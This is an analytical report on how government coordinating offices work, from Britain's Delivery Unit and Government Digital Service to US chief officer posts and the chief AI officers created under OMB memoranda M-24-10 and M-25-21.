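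Compliance is the easiest level to measure, but it matters least unless it leads to something else. Results matter most but are the hardest to attribute to an office, partly because governments create offices when a problem is already getting attention. For example, complaints about a service might average 100 a year and vary by chance. If a prime minister appoints a coordinator after a year with 140, the next year will probably bring about 100 whatever the coordinator does, and the office can report a fall of 29 percent. The attention that prompts a new office also brings money, new laws and press coverage, any of which might explain an improvement.

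Targets cause another difficulty, because a manager whose career depends on a number can improve it without improving the service.

Comparing places is the best way round the timing problem. Suppose one country adopts a policy and its neighbour does not. In the first, the share of patients waiting more than a year for an operation falls from 20 percent to 5, and in the neighbour it falls from 15 percent to 12. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

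(20 − 5) − (15 − 12) = 12 percentage points

Comparing a country with its neighbour gives the right estimate only if the country would otherwise have improved as much as the neighbour did. Researchers can rarely make this kind of comparison for a coordinating office, because a country normally has one centre of government and every department deals with it.

### Six levers

| Lever | How it puts pressure on a department | How a department can get round it |
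|---|---|---|
| Spending approval | The department cannot spend above a set amount until the office agrees | Ask for more than it needs, or split one contract into several |
| Sign-off | A project cannot go ahead until the office agrees that it meets a standard | Get a minister to promise a launch date first |
| Compulsory reporting | The department has to supply data on a schedule | Send late, vague or flattering data |
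| Targets reviewed by the head of government | A minister has to explain poor figures in person | Wait until the leader loses interest |
| Technical help | The office lends people who can solve a problem | Decline the help |
| Publication | Outsiders can see which departments are doing badly | Ignore it, if nobody outside acts on the information |

The levers work best together. Reporting provides information for using the other five, but has little force without them. Spending approval is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, because a refusal immediately costs the department money. The US drug czar's certification of budgets is a weaker version, since others make the final decision. Agencies' chief officers can send reports to the centre and take its requests back to their agencies.

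### The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit

Tony Blair's government had targets for British departments in 1998, three years before it had an office to pursue them. The Treasury introduced Public Service Agreements that year, which set out the improvements departments promised to make, and departments hurriedly supplied about 600 targets. The Treasury had already settled their budgets, so they lost nothing by missing a target. *Civil Service Reform in the Real World* (Panchamia and Thomas, 2014) uses interviews with officials to describe what happened next.

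In June 2001 Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit under Michael Barber, who had run a similar effort on school standards. With about 40 staff, it concentrated on 17 targets for health, education, crime and transport. It rated each target on a traffic-light scale, and a department could change a rating only by producing evidence. Every couple of months, Blair met the minister and senior officials of each department for one to three hours. Barber opened these "stocktakes" with a presentation on one problem. When a target stalled, the unit and the department formed a joint team, which usually spent six weeks finding the cause and then drew up an action plan.

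The unit could not cut a budget or dismiss anyone. Panchamia and Thomas attribute its influence to the stocktakes, meetings in which ministers had to account for their figures to Blair. Two comparisons support this explanation. The Treasury monitored the targets outside Blair's priorities without such meetings, and officials saw that monitoring as window dressing. From about 2003, the Iraq war and pressure to resign took up Blair's time, and he became less involved in the stocktakes. The unit then struggled at times to get departments to act, although it still had its staff, data and methods.

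This evidence comes largely from people who worked in or alongside the unit, and Thomas had been its interim head. Barber also chose targets that were easy to measure and that his staff knew something about, which improved the unit's chances of success.

In 2007 Gordon Brown's government gave the unit a harder job. It replaced the old targets with 30 priorities, many of which cut across departments, and backed them with 153 measures. Ministers now answered to cabinet committees and rarely to Brown. One official told Panchamia and Thomas that it was difficult to motivate a department to play a supporting part when another would take the credit. The arrangement lasted less than three years, during a financial crisis, so the evidence from it is limited. Still, the unit had done its best work by pressing one department at a time on goals that the department was already responsible for, whereas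 governments usually set up a coordinating office because no department is responsible for the goal.

### Hospital waiting times

The unit's supporters often point to hospitals. *Tracking delivery* (Gold, 2017), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reported that the number of patients waiting more than a year for surgery fell from over 40,000 to below 10,000 between 2001 and 2003. These figures alone don't show what caused the fall, because the government was also spending much more on the health service. But Scotland and Wales offer a comparison, because they ran their own health services after 1999 and had extra money too, but did not copy England's methods.

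In 2000, England announced a limit of 18 months on waits for planned hospital admissions, to be met by March 2001, and then cut it in stages to six months by December 2005. Each hospital received a public rating of up to three stars. Managers of the worst-rated hospitals could lose their jobs, while managers of the best gained more freedom in running theirs. Scotland kept a limit of 12 months for most of the period and did not publish figures for individual hospitals.

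*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland and estimated that the English targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by much more. It found no harm to the quality of treatment or to work without targets, such as emergency care. It did find that hospitals had suspended or removed some patients from the waiting list, though without apparent harm to their health. The same team's *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) found that the size of England's advantage over Scotland varied between published and unpublished data, but England did better in both.

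*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared English hospitals with Welsh ones. Wales had targets too, but hospital managers there believed that failure would bring them extra money. In England, six of the 12 chief executives whose hospitals received no stars in 2001 lost their jobs. The paper estimated that the nine-month target cut the number of patients waiting between nine and 12 months by 67 percent at a typical English hospital, and that under the earlier 18-, 15- and 12-month targets the number over the limit fell to zero. It also found some signs that hospitals at first reshuffled patients to meet particular targets, which lengthened the average wait.

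Meeting a target can also have unplanned consequences. From 2004, English emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours, and managers risked dismissal if they fell short, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) measured the effect from how patients' departures bunched around the four-hour limit. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. Doctors also admitted more of them to hospital, possibly to meet the target. Deaths fell by 14 percent, and in an earlier version of the paper Gruber and colleagues judged that this was probably due more to the shorter waits than to the extra admissions.

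These studies are the best evidence that central pressure can change results for the public, but they are weaker evidence that the Delivery Unit itself did so. The government announced the waiting-time targets before the unit existed, and the threat to managers' jobs came from the health service's own hierarchy. Blair's stocktakes may have kept the health department working on the problem, but no comparison separates their effect from that of the star ratings. An AI coordination office could copy the reporting and the targets, but it would need a department's cooperation to put anyone's job at risk.

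### Delivery units abroad

Other governments copied the British unit. Gold counted delivery units serving heads of government in about 25 countries, and found that more than half of the national and regional units had appeared within the previous two years. Some units were associated with large improvements. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, where a unit tracked vaccinators by GPS, their attendance rose from 22 percent to over 90 percent between 2014 and 2015. Infant deaths in the US state of Maryland fell from 8 per 1,000 births in 2008 to 6.5 in 2014, after the governor's unit took up the problem. Reported street crime in Malaysia fell by 35 percent in a year.

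The attendance figure is the most convincing, because it measures what the unit set out to change and the change was large and quick. But it measures practice, and children benefit only if the vaccinators who attend also give vaccinations. The Maryland and Malaysian figures measure results, but they have no comparison group, and police can reduce reported crime by recording fewer crimes. Gold acknowledged that few units had any way to measure their own impact. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Delivery Units Deliver?* (2018) looked at 14 governments in Latin America and the Caribbean and concluded that units had improved management, but only under certain preconditions.

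The failures are more informative because they share a pattern of lost support from the leader. Eight units closed between 2014 and 2017, including those of Chile, Australia, Wales and Tanzania. New leaders closed some quickly, and in other cases the leader lost interest before the unit closed. Tanzania's president was supposed to meet his unit monthly but met it about once a quarter, and he stopped before the 2015 election. Australian departments became slow to answer their unit's requests once they suspected that the prime minister no longer backed it.

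Units also failed when they took on too much. Jordan's unit tracked so many projects that it turned into a project management office and lost senior officials' attention. Ontario's unit had to lead several flagship policies as well as monitor performance, and urgent policy work crowded out the monitoring. Gold relied on interviews with staff, consultants and sponsors, who have reason to blame a leader's neglect or a bad remit before they blame the model itself.

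### The Government Digital Service

Unlike the Delivery Unit, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) controlled some of departments' spending. David Cameron's government set it up in the Cabinet Office in 2011 to improve online services and stop departments overpaying for technology. Departments needed approval for digital spending above £100,000, and GDS ran these controls on the Treasury's behalf. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, gave it strong political support.

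The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) gives reported savings of £1.3 billion from the Government Digital Service's (GDS) spending controls over the five years to April 2016. Yearly figures, which government internal auditors checked, ranged from £91 million in 2013–14 to £391 million in 2014–15, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. These savings depend on an estimate of what departments would have spent otherwise, which a department can inflate by asking for more when it expects a cut. In 2015–16, requests for £1 million or less took up 47 percent of the time GDS staff spent on the controls and produced 1 percent of the savings.

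Departments moved their websites to a single site, GOV.UK, by the end of 2014. Many public bodies also adopted "agile" software development, which works in short cycles, and three-quarters of respondents to a 2015 survey agreed that new digital leaders were breaking down barriers between IT staff and the rest of the organisation. But although GDS had set out to bring in smaller suppliers, large companies still received 94 percent of departments' IT spending in 2015–16, only one percentage point less than three years earlier.

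Results were more modest. GDS chose 25 services to redesign as examples for the rest of government. In 2015 it had financial data on 22 of them and found that the benefits outweighed the costs in 12. In nearly two-thirds, the online service had improved but the old systems behind it were no more efficient. GDS also built an identity check called Verify, which it wanted every department to use. Twelve services adopted it, and nine of them also let people log in another way.

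Maude and the head of GDS, Mike Bracken, both left their posts in 2015. GDS's budget then grew from £96 million to £150 million in a year, and its staff was due to rise from 653 to 911. But the National Audit Office reported in 2017 that GDS was moving to a more collaborative approach and making its spending controls less of a burden on departments.

Tom Loosemore, one of the founders of GDS, told MPs in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that spending control had been GDS's most important lever and added, "That role has gone." Somebody had told him that departments now treated the officials who ran the controls like birdwatchers. In 2019 the MPs agreed that GDS had lost momentum and authority since Maude's departure, according to UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government*. The UK's drop from first place in 2016 to fourth in 2018 in a UN survey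 of online government may support their view, though a country can fall in a ranking because others improve.

Loosemore was defending his own record, and by then he worked for a consultancy that advised governments on the same subject. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, disagreed. He argued in Civil Service World's *Dowden* that GDS was now established enough to work more cooperatively and still oversee spending. Later figures partly support him. *Organising for Digital Delivery* estimated benefits of £2.3 billion over four years from the 2015 spending review, mostly from spending controls and joint purchasing. Because that total includes joint purchasing, it is hard to compare with the earlier £1.3 billion, but the spending controls were still saving money, so they cannot have disappeared entirely.

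The controls probably went on cutting bills after they had lost much of their power to change how departments worked. GDS has since moved to the science department, and in 2025 MPs doubted whether that department had the authority to change the others, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*. By December 2025 GDS was again relying on the Treasury, working with it to stop departments from diverting money meant for replacing old systems, PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the government was spending £26 billion a year on digital technology without a detailed, measurable plan.

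### Offices with access but little power

Blair created the Social Exclusion Unit in the Cabinet Office in December 1997 to produce "joined-up" answers to problems that several departments shared, such as truancy and homelessness. The unit had access to him and could publish reports, but it did not control departments' budgets. Its best-known success was in reducing rough sleeping. Its 1998 report set a target of cutting the number of people sleeping on England's streets by two-thirds by 2002. Officials counted about 1,850 on a single night in 1998 and 532 in late 2001.

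The unit had diagnosed the problem, but a separate Rough Sleepers Unit, with its own budget of about £200 million, carried out most of the work. Some people in the homelessness sector alleged that outreach teams had moved people indoors for the night of the count. The improvement did not last. By autumn 2017 the official estimate of people sleeping rough was about 4,750, although a change of method in 2010 makes the early and late figures hard to compare.

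The unit's 1999 report on teenage pregnancy had a slower effect, if it had one. It set a target of halving the conception rate among girls under 18 in England by 2010. The rate had fallen by about a quarter by then and by half by 2014, eight years after the unit closed. It fell most in the areas that had received the most money under the strategy. Those areas also began with the highest rates, so they had the most room to improve, and teenage pregnancy was falling in other rich countries too.

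The academic research on joined-up government is mostly case studies like these. Christopher Pollitt, who surveyed it in 2003, noted that working across departments can blur responsibility, takes a lot of staff time and is hard to evaluate.

Since the 1970s, most democracies have set up a ministry, commission or bureau for women's policy to promote women's interests across government. These offices usually have few powers over departments. The political scientists Dorothy McBride and Amy Mazur led a network of researchers who studied them. Their book, *The Politics of State Feminism* (2010), compares about 130 policy debates in 13 Western democracies, on subjects including abortion, prostitution, job training and political representation.

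For each debate, the researchers recorded whether the government's decision matched what the women's movement wanted and whether women from the movement took part in making it. They then classified the office as one of four types. An "insider" office took up the movement's goals and got them into the terms of the debate. A "marginal" office took up the goals but had no influence on the terms. A "symbolic" office did neither, and a "non-feminist" office influenced the debate in a direction the movement did not want.

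Researchers found offices of every type. Movements often won without an office's help, which seemed to matter most when other conditions were against the movement. No single design, such as placing the office close to the head of government, worked everywhere.

The study's main weakness is that it measures success by whether decisions matched a movement's demands, which does not show that departments changed their practice, since a favourable law can go unenforced. The researchers also chose which debates to include. And a strong movement may win both a sympathetic office and a favourable law, in which case the office would look effective without having contributed.

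### The objection that these offices are symbols

Sceptics think most coordinating offices are for show. A leader gets credit for creating one on the day of the announcement, long before anyone can check whether it works. Panchamia and Thomas say the benefits of reform for those who lead it include being seen to act and making a reputation. An office with no leverage over departments has to ask for their cooperation, and they respond with whatever takes the least effort, which is attending meetings and doing paperwork. Meanwhile, a minister who faces an awkward question can say that the coordinator is dealing with it. On this view, the office may make things worse, because departments feel less responsible and everyone has more meetings.

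Evidence supports each part of this argument. McBride and Mazur found offices that met their strict definition of symbolic. In 2000, at the height of the government's enthusiasm for joined-up working, the Cabinet Office review *Reaching Out* found that local bodies faced too many separate government initiatives, with too little coordination between them. Gold warned that a unit that has lost its influence can create a false sense of security, because people assume someone is still checking.

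Defenders of such offices usually argue that governments miss them after closing them, but revivals don't settle whether the offices work, because ministers could also want one back because it looks good. Cameron's government abolished the Delivery Unit in 2010 and created a similar Implementation Unit in 2012. Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible for the abolition, later called it "a terrible mistake", according to the Institute for Government's *How to make delivery units work*. Keir Starmer turned to the idea again in autumn 2025, and Conway and Howes advised him in *How Keir Starmer's government can be built for delivery* to learn from Blair's unit.

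A better reply is that departments' behaviour evidently varied with what an office could do to them. If these offices were only symbols, it would make no difference whether the prime minister attended meetings or the Treasury backed the spending controls. But British departments took the 17 priority targets seriously while treating the others as a formality, and they responded less when Blair withdrew. Australian departments did much the same. MPs heard that departments had stopped paying attention to GDS even as its money and staff grew.

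This reply holds only for offices that have levers over departments, and the others may well be symbolic. It also does not show that the benefits outweigh the burden, since hardly anyone measures how much time departments spend dealing with these offices. Even the audit office's figure for small spending requests covers only the time of GDS's own staff.

### What the stronger cases have in common

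In the cases with the best evidence, departments or hospitals had to supply regular figures that they could not easily dispute, and somebody with authority imposed consequences for bad ones. English hospital managers could lose their jobs, Blair's ministers faced an uncomfortable meeting with him, and departments under the digital spending controls could have spending requests refused. The American effort to fix the Year 2000 bug, which used quarterly reports and public grades, also fits this pattern.

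Publishing performance figures has less effect on its own. Besley and colleagues cite reviews of American health care and studies of central government in Norway and the UK that found little effect. But they also cite a study that credits the US register of toxic chemical releases, which lets the public identify the worst polluters, with a 45 percent fall in releases over eight years. The English star ratings also worked partly through reputation, but they ranked every hospital in a form anyone could understand and came with a threat to managers' jobs.

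No comparison isolates the effect of technical help. Officials who worked with the Delivery Unit valued its joint reviews, and the help probably made them more willing to share bad news. Loosemore thought that departments needed support from the centre as well as pressure, since some of their own staff wanted to do the right thing and met resistance. The effect of sign-off is also hard to separate, because GDS used it alongside spending approval. The audit office found that departments often could not predict how GDS would interpret its standards, which makes a sign-off rule burdensome even for a department that wants to comply.

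Most of these powers belonged to someone else. The Delivery Unit relied on Blair's authority and GDS relied on the Treasury's. The source affects how long a power lasts, because a prime minister's attention can shift within months, whereas a finance ministry reviews spending every year under every government. Maude, who created the spending controls, still argued for strong ones years later in his *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls*.

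Some effects outlasted the offices. Several of the Delivery Unit's staff and methods reappeared in the Implementation Unit, and a few cross-departmental boards kept meeting for a while after 2010. Many officials had come to see results as part of their job. Others noticed the loss of pressure, and one told Panchamia and Thomas that they had never felt less scrutinised by the centre. The four-hour emergency target remained at a lower threshold of 95 percent, but from 2015 hospitals collectively missed it for years as demand rose and staff and beds ran short. GOV.UK has lasted better because departments gave up their own sites when they moved to it, and going back would mean building new ones.

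## Chief officer roles, from information officers to AI officers

A central office that wants a department to supply figures or change a practice needs someone inside the department to work with. Since 1990 the US government has met that need by requiring agencies to name one senior official responsible for finance, then one each for information technology, data, and now AI. All four requirements still stand. Auditors have followed the older posts for decades, and their findings are the best guide to how agencies are likely to use their chief AI officers.

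### Three posts created by law

| Post | Legal basis | What the officer answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Chief financial officer | Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 | Accounts and financial reporting |
| Chief information officer (CIO) | Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 | Technology spending, security, records, privacy |
| Chief data officer | Evidence Act of 2018 | Data quality and open data |
| Chief AI officer | Executive order of 2023, then OMB memoranda | The agency's use of AI and its risks |

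Chief financial officers have the clearest record of improvement. After the 1990 act, Congress required the 24 largest agencies to produce audited accounts every year. Six of them received a clean opinion from their auditors for 1996, and 22 did for 2019, though the Defense Department has never received one. The officers can't take all the credit, because Congress imposed the audits at about the same time. But auditors told each officer every year what was wrong, and Congress could read the same opinion, a clearer test than any later chief officer has faced.

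The CIO's post grew out of the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which required each agency to name a senior official to manage its information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chief Information Officers (CIOs)* (2024). The 1996 act renamed these officials and gave them duties over technology spending. For *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2011), GAO questioned 30 CIOs about 13 areas of work that the law assigns to them or that GAO considers critical. Most CIOs were responsible for only seven of the 13, such as security and planning. They spent over two-thirds of their time on technology and less than a third on information duties such as records and privacy. Other offices often shared the information duties, so this work was not necessarily neglected.

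Federal CIOs also leave quickly. GAO found in 2004 that their median time in post since the 1996 act was about two years, although CIOs most often said they needed three to five years to become effective. The 2011 review again found a median of about two years. Private-sector CIOs who answered a later survey had an average tenure of about six years, according to GAO's *Chief Information Officers*. A few people who stay for decades can raise an average well above the median, so the real gap may be smaller than four years.

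The law requires CIOs to report directly to the head of their agency. In 2004, 19 of 27 said they did. By 2011 the count was 17 of 30, according to Nextgov's *Average tenure for agency CIOs is hovering at two years, GAO says* (2011). CIOs disagreed about how much the formal reporting line mattered, but agreed that they needed access to the agency's head.

In 2011 CIOs generally told GAO that they had enough legal authority but had trouble using it. They did not always control technology spending and had little say over hiring and firing or the performance of the CIOs in their department's bureaus. In 2014 Congress passed another law to give them more control over budgets and contracts.

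GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) found that none of the 24 largest agencies had fully written the CIO's legal duties into their own policies, and most had not fully covered any of the six areas of duty. Nine of the 15 cabinet departments still had GAO's recommendation open when it last updated their entries, between December 2024 and August 2025. The Treasury had fully closed two of its 28 gaps in almost seven years, while the State Department had fully closed 19 of its 24. OMB agreed in 2018 to define what authority CIOs should have over spending but had not started by January 2025.

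Officials at most agencies replied that their CIOs carried out these duties even where no policy required it. That may be true, but a CIO arguing with a bureau is in a weaker position if the department's rules don't mention the power the CIO is trying to use.

Evidence on chief data officers is thinner. GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* describes a survey that the Data Foundation and the consultancy Deloitte ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Thirty percent of the data officers who replied were also their agency's chief AI officer. Nick Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, said that collaboration with the private sector and the public had declined significantly, which he took as a sign that agencies were combining roles faster than they were adding resources. But only 12 percent of the 189 people surveyed replied, or about 23, so the 30 percent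 represents about seven people. The busiest officers may also have been the least likely to reply.

### How the AI officer outlived the order behind it

President Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released draft rules for agencies two days later, so its staff had evidently begun work before he signed. The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), came out on 28 March 2024 and gave every agency 60 days to designate a chief AI officer.

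Three days after revoking Biden's order in January 2025, Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise M-24-10 within 60 days. On 3 April, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, which gave each agency 60 days to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer.

Trump's revocation cancelled the order but not what agencies had done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out, and this is partly why the post survived. For ten weeks the officers kept working under a memorandum based mainly on the revoked order.

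Other instruments also gave OMB a reason to keep somebody in the job. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace the rules to two statutes and an earlier Trump order:

- The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI.
- The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to list their uses of AI.
- Trump's order of December 2020 set nine principles for those uses and had agencies name responsible officials. Biden never revoked it.

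These instruments do not require a "chief AI officer", but somebody has to compile the lists and write the plans. Under M-25-21, which cites the 2020 act, agencies must submit compliance plans every two years until 2036. OMB could have given the work to CIOs and dropped the title, but this would have saved little, since most of the officers already held the role alongside another job.

The title also suited a new purpose, because a president can use an official in each agency to push for buying more AI or, if worried about the technology, to slow its adoption. The National Economic Council has lasted for a similar reason.

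Friedler and Selbst conclude that government needs documents like these to function, so a new administration will tend to rewrite rather than scrap them. Friedler worked in Biden's White House and contributed to M-24-10, which gives her a reason to stress its influence. But large parts of the two texts match, and anyone can check this by comparing them.

### From managing risk to promoting adoption

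| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 14,700 words | About 9,700 words |
| Uses that need extra care | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| If a use breaks the minimum rules | Agency must stop it | Agency must stop it |
| Telling people whom an AI decision has harmed | Required | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out of AI decisions | Required | Dropped |
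| Watching for discrimination | Separate requirement | Part of general monitoring |
| Lowest grade for an officer at a smaller agency | GS-15 | GS-14 |

M-25-21 lets smaller agencies appoint a slightly more junior officer on the General Schedule (GS), the main federal pay scale. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) recast the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". M-25-21 lists promoting innovation and adoption first among their duties.

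OMB removed a third of the words, and Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that they often can't tell whether it cut a passage to save space or to change policy. Some of the cuts are hard to explain as editing. OMB dropped election systems from its list of uses that agencies should presume to be risky, along with education uses such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions. It also removed the rights to notice and to opt out. The rules on testing and monitoring systems changed much less than the rules on what agencies owe the people those systems affect. Denford and colleagues' argument that the officers' council moved from safeguards towards adoption therefore holds for the memorandum's priorities and for individual rights, but less well for its technical safeguards.

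### What a chief AI officer can do

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to recommend which disability claims to approve. M-25-21 sets out roughly these steps:

1. Officials decide whether the use is high-impact. It is if the model's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, which includes access to government services. An official who thinks that a use on OMB's list does not qualify has to notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer can overrule the decision.
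2. Before launch, the agency tests the model and writes an impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop it looks for gaps.
3. A named official signs to accept the risk. This need not be the chief AI officer, because OMB wants agencies to leave such decisions to the "lowest appropriate level".
4. After launch, the agency monitors the results, trains the staff who use the model, keeps suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, gives claimants a way to appeal.
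5. The agency adds the model to its public inventory of AI uses, which it must update at least once a year.

An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the model, with two exceptions. The chief AI officer can certify a pilot of limited scale and duration, or can waive one or more of the practices. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing that following the rule would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, and must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

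Chief AI officers have two of the levers that helped central offices in Britain, compulsory reporting and a weak form of sign-off. They lack spending approval, since they only advise the agency's head and chief financial officer on AI investments. Their strongest personal power is the waiver, which allows a system to go ahead. To stop a system, an officer has to classify it as high-impact, show that it breaks a rule and rely on the agency to comply. The second ground for a waiver leaves much to the officer's judgment, and the officer is also responsible for promoting AI.

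Turnover may also weaken the yearly renewal of waivers. If chief AI officers stay as long as CIOs have, about half of those who grant a waiver will have left by its second renewal. Their successors will have to judge a risk assessment they did not write.

Which AI uses count as high-impact depends heavily on how agencies interpret "principal basis". In August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies that AI tools that support the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But the definition covers decisions about access to employment, and under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The personnel office's reading is defensible if a manager weighs each application, but much less so if the manager interviews only the tool's top-ranked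 applicants.

The rules also do not apply to AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, and neither they nor the Defense Department has to publish an inventory.

### Designations, plans and empty posts

In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched the public record for 266 federal agencies as of 20 October 2024 and found named chief AI officers at 80. All 24 of the largest agencies had one, as did nine of the 11 other agencies with 1,000 or more staff. Many of the rest were bureaus inside larger departments, and it was unclear whether they needed their own officer.

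Compliance plans followed a similar pattern. Fifty-five agencies had published either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the rules, including 30 of the 35 large agencies (86 percent). By comparison, only five of the 40 agencies covered by a 2019 order on AI had published the plans it required. Wang and colleagues consider this a significant improvement, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress because the 2019 plans concerned how agencies would regulate AI, which is a different and perhaps harder task.

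Of the 42 agencies with full plans, 37 mentioned an internal AI board and 25 had written guidance for staff on generative AI. Only 14 described safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards worked. Publishing a plan is only minimal compliance, and the study could not show whether any agency tested a system differently because of its plan.

Money and expertise were short. About two-thirds of agencies requested no specific funds for AI in their 2025 budgets. Those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to support the chief AI officer, which might pay for one or two people. The Defense Department was an exception, proposing $435 million. Only a minority of the officers appeared to have worked in AI before, and one told Wang and colleagues that the officers' council knew too little about AI.

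That study describes the posts at the end of the Biden administration. The closest thing to an update is GovCIO Media's October 2026 roster of 25 agencies. The table groups the agencies by whether the roster lists a second senior post for the officer.

| Position in October 2026 | Agencies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent officer with another senior post | Agriculture, Commerce, Education, Labor, Environmental Protection Agency, Federal Trade Commission | 6 |
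| Permanent officer, no other post given | Defense, Treasury, General Services Administration, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 4 |
| Acting officer with another senior post | Health, State, NASA | 3 |
| Acting officer, no other post given | Transportation, Veterans Affairs, National Science Foundation, personnel office | 4 |
| No clear officer | Interior, National Archives | 2 |
| Unknown | Justice, Energy, Homeland Security, Housing, Social Security, CISA | 6 |

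The list therefore shows only four of the 25 agencies with a permanent officer who holds no second post, and the true number may be lower. The Treasury's officer was also counselor to the secretary in July, according to GovCIO Media & Research. At the Defense Department, the job combines AI with the department's other digital work.

GovCIO Media also found people whose titles do not match their agency's records. The Interior Department's compliance plan names a chief AI officer who, according to his LinkedIn profile, became an "AI Systems Architect" in February. The personnel office's plan names an acting officer whose profile lists his job as running staff learning.

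Chief AI officers turn over quickly. In July 2026 GovCIO Media & Research listed eight departments whose chief AI officer also held another post. By 19 October three of the eight, at Health, Homeland Security and Housing, had left the role. At the historical rate of CIO departures, fewer than one of the eight would be expected to leave in three months. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives no sign that the AI post is more stable than the CIO post. Less than three years after Biden's order, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* could already study 27 former officers, and it found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers.

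M-25-21 makes the chief AI officers of the 24 largest agencies members of the Chief AI Officers Council, but the council's *Leadership & Members* page lists only 21 agencies. It omits the Social Security Administration, the Small Business Administration and the Agency for International Development, which the administration closed in 2025. The chair named there, Gregory Barbaccia, held two other posts besides his job as federal CIO, and OMB said he was due to leave at the end of August.

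The council will end automatically on 3 April 2030, five years after the memorandum, unless the budget director approves an extension. The next president takes office in January 2029 and will have about 14 months to decide whether to keep it.

### Whether agencies carry out the checks

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses followed the minimum practices. Agencies had to be ready to report this to OMB but did not have to announce it, so outsiders must rely on the inventories and published waiver summaries, which can mislead. An agency that lists few high-impact uses may run few risky systems, or it may have read the definition narrowly, as the personnel office did with hiring tools.

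Audits give more direct evidence, but only for a few places. GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Given the size of its budget request, the department was not short of money for AI as a whole, so the empty positions probably reflect its priorities or trouble with hiring.

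The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs raised a different problem in January 2026. The department's health service had approved general-purpose AI chat tools for use with patient information, but had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks to patients. M-25-21 does not handle such tools well, because it classifies individual uses and a doctor may use the same chatbot in a dozen ways in a day. Drafting a letter is harmless, but summarising a patient's history can lead to a wrong prescription even if the chatbot's output is never the principal basis for the decision.

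Workforce cuts make it harder for agencies to follow rules that require people to oversee or review AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the view of a technology official at the Agriculture Department, who may have been referring to routine uses as well as high-impact ones. M-25-21 requires human oversight only for high-impact uses. But an agency without enough staff to check routine output will also struggle to find an independent reviewer for a model that affects benefits.

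Many of the specialists who might have done this work were recent hires when the cuts began. About a quarter of the government's AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, so many of those hires were still on probation in February 2025 and easy to dismiss. A chief AI officer can therefore keep the title but have no staff left to run tests.

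### One official, two jobs

Dual-hatting, or giving the AI title to someone who already holds another full post, has been normal from the start. Wang and colleagues found that 71 of the 80 officers they identified (89 percent) had another executive role, most often CIO.

Supporters of combining the AI role with an existing post argue that a new officer with no budget needs the authority of another position. A CIO already has a say in technology purchases, a seat at senior meetings and a staff who know the agency's systems. A bureau has to take the CIO's objections to an AI contract seriously because it will need the CIO's approval for something else later. Officers told Wang and colleagues that agencies often resist creating another senior post and that an insider could meet OMB's deadlines sooner. Hart adds that an official who looks after both data and AI will know whether the data are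 good enough for the model.

The case against giving one person several roles is mostly about time. Taka Ariga, who was at the same time chief AI officer, chief data officer and a director at the personnel office, defended the arrangement as a deliberate choice, but told GovCIO Media & Research that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". Officers at larger agencies told Wang and colleagues that just answering questions from Congress, auditors and journalists could strain someone with two jobs.

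The history of the CIO supports both sides to some extent. CIOs who managed both technology and information gave most of their time to technology, where a failed system brings immediate complaints. AI risk reviews resemble the privacy and records work that got less attention, in that nobody notices a skipped review until something goes wrong. AI officers also get less authority from CIOs than they appear to, because many departments still have not written the CIO's own powers into their policies.

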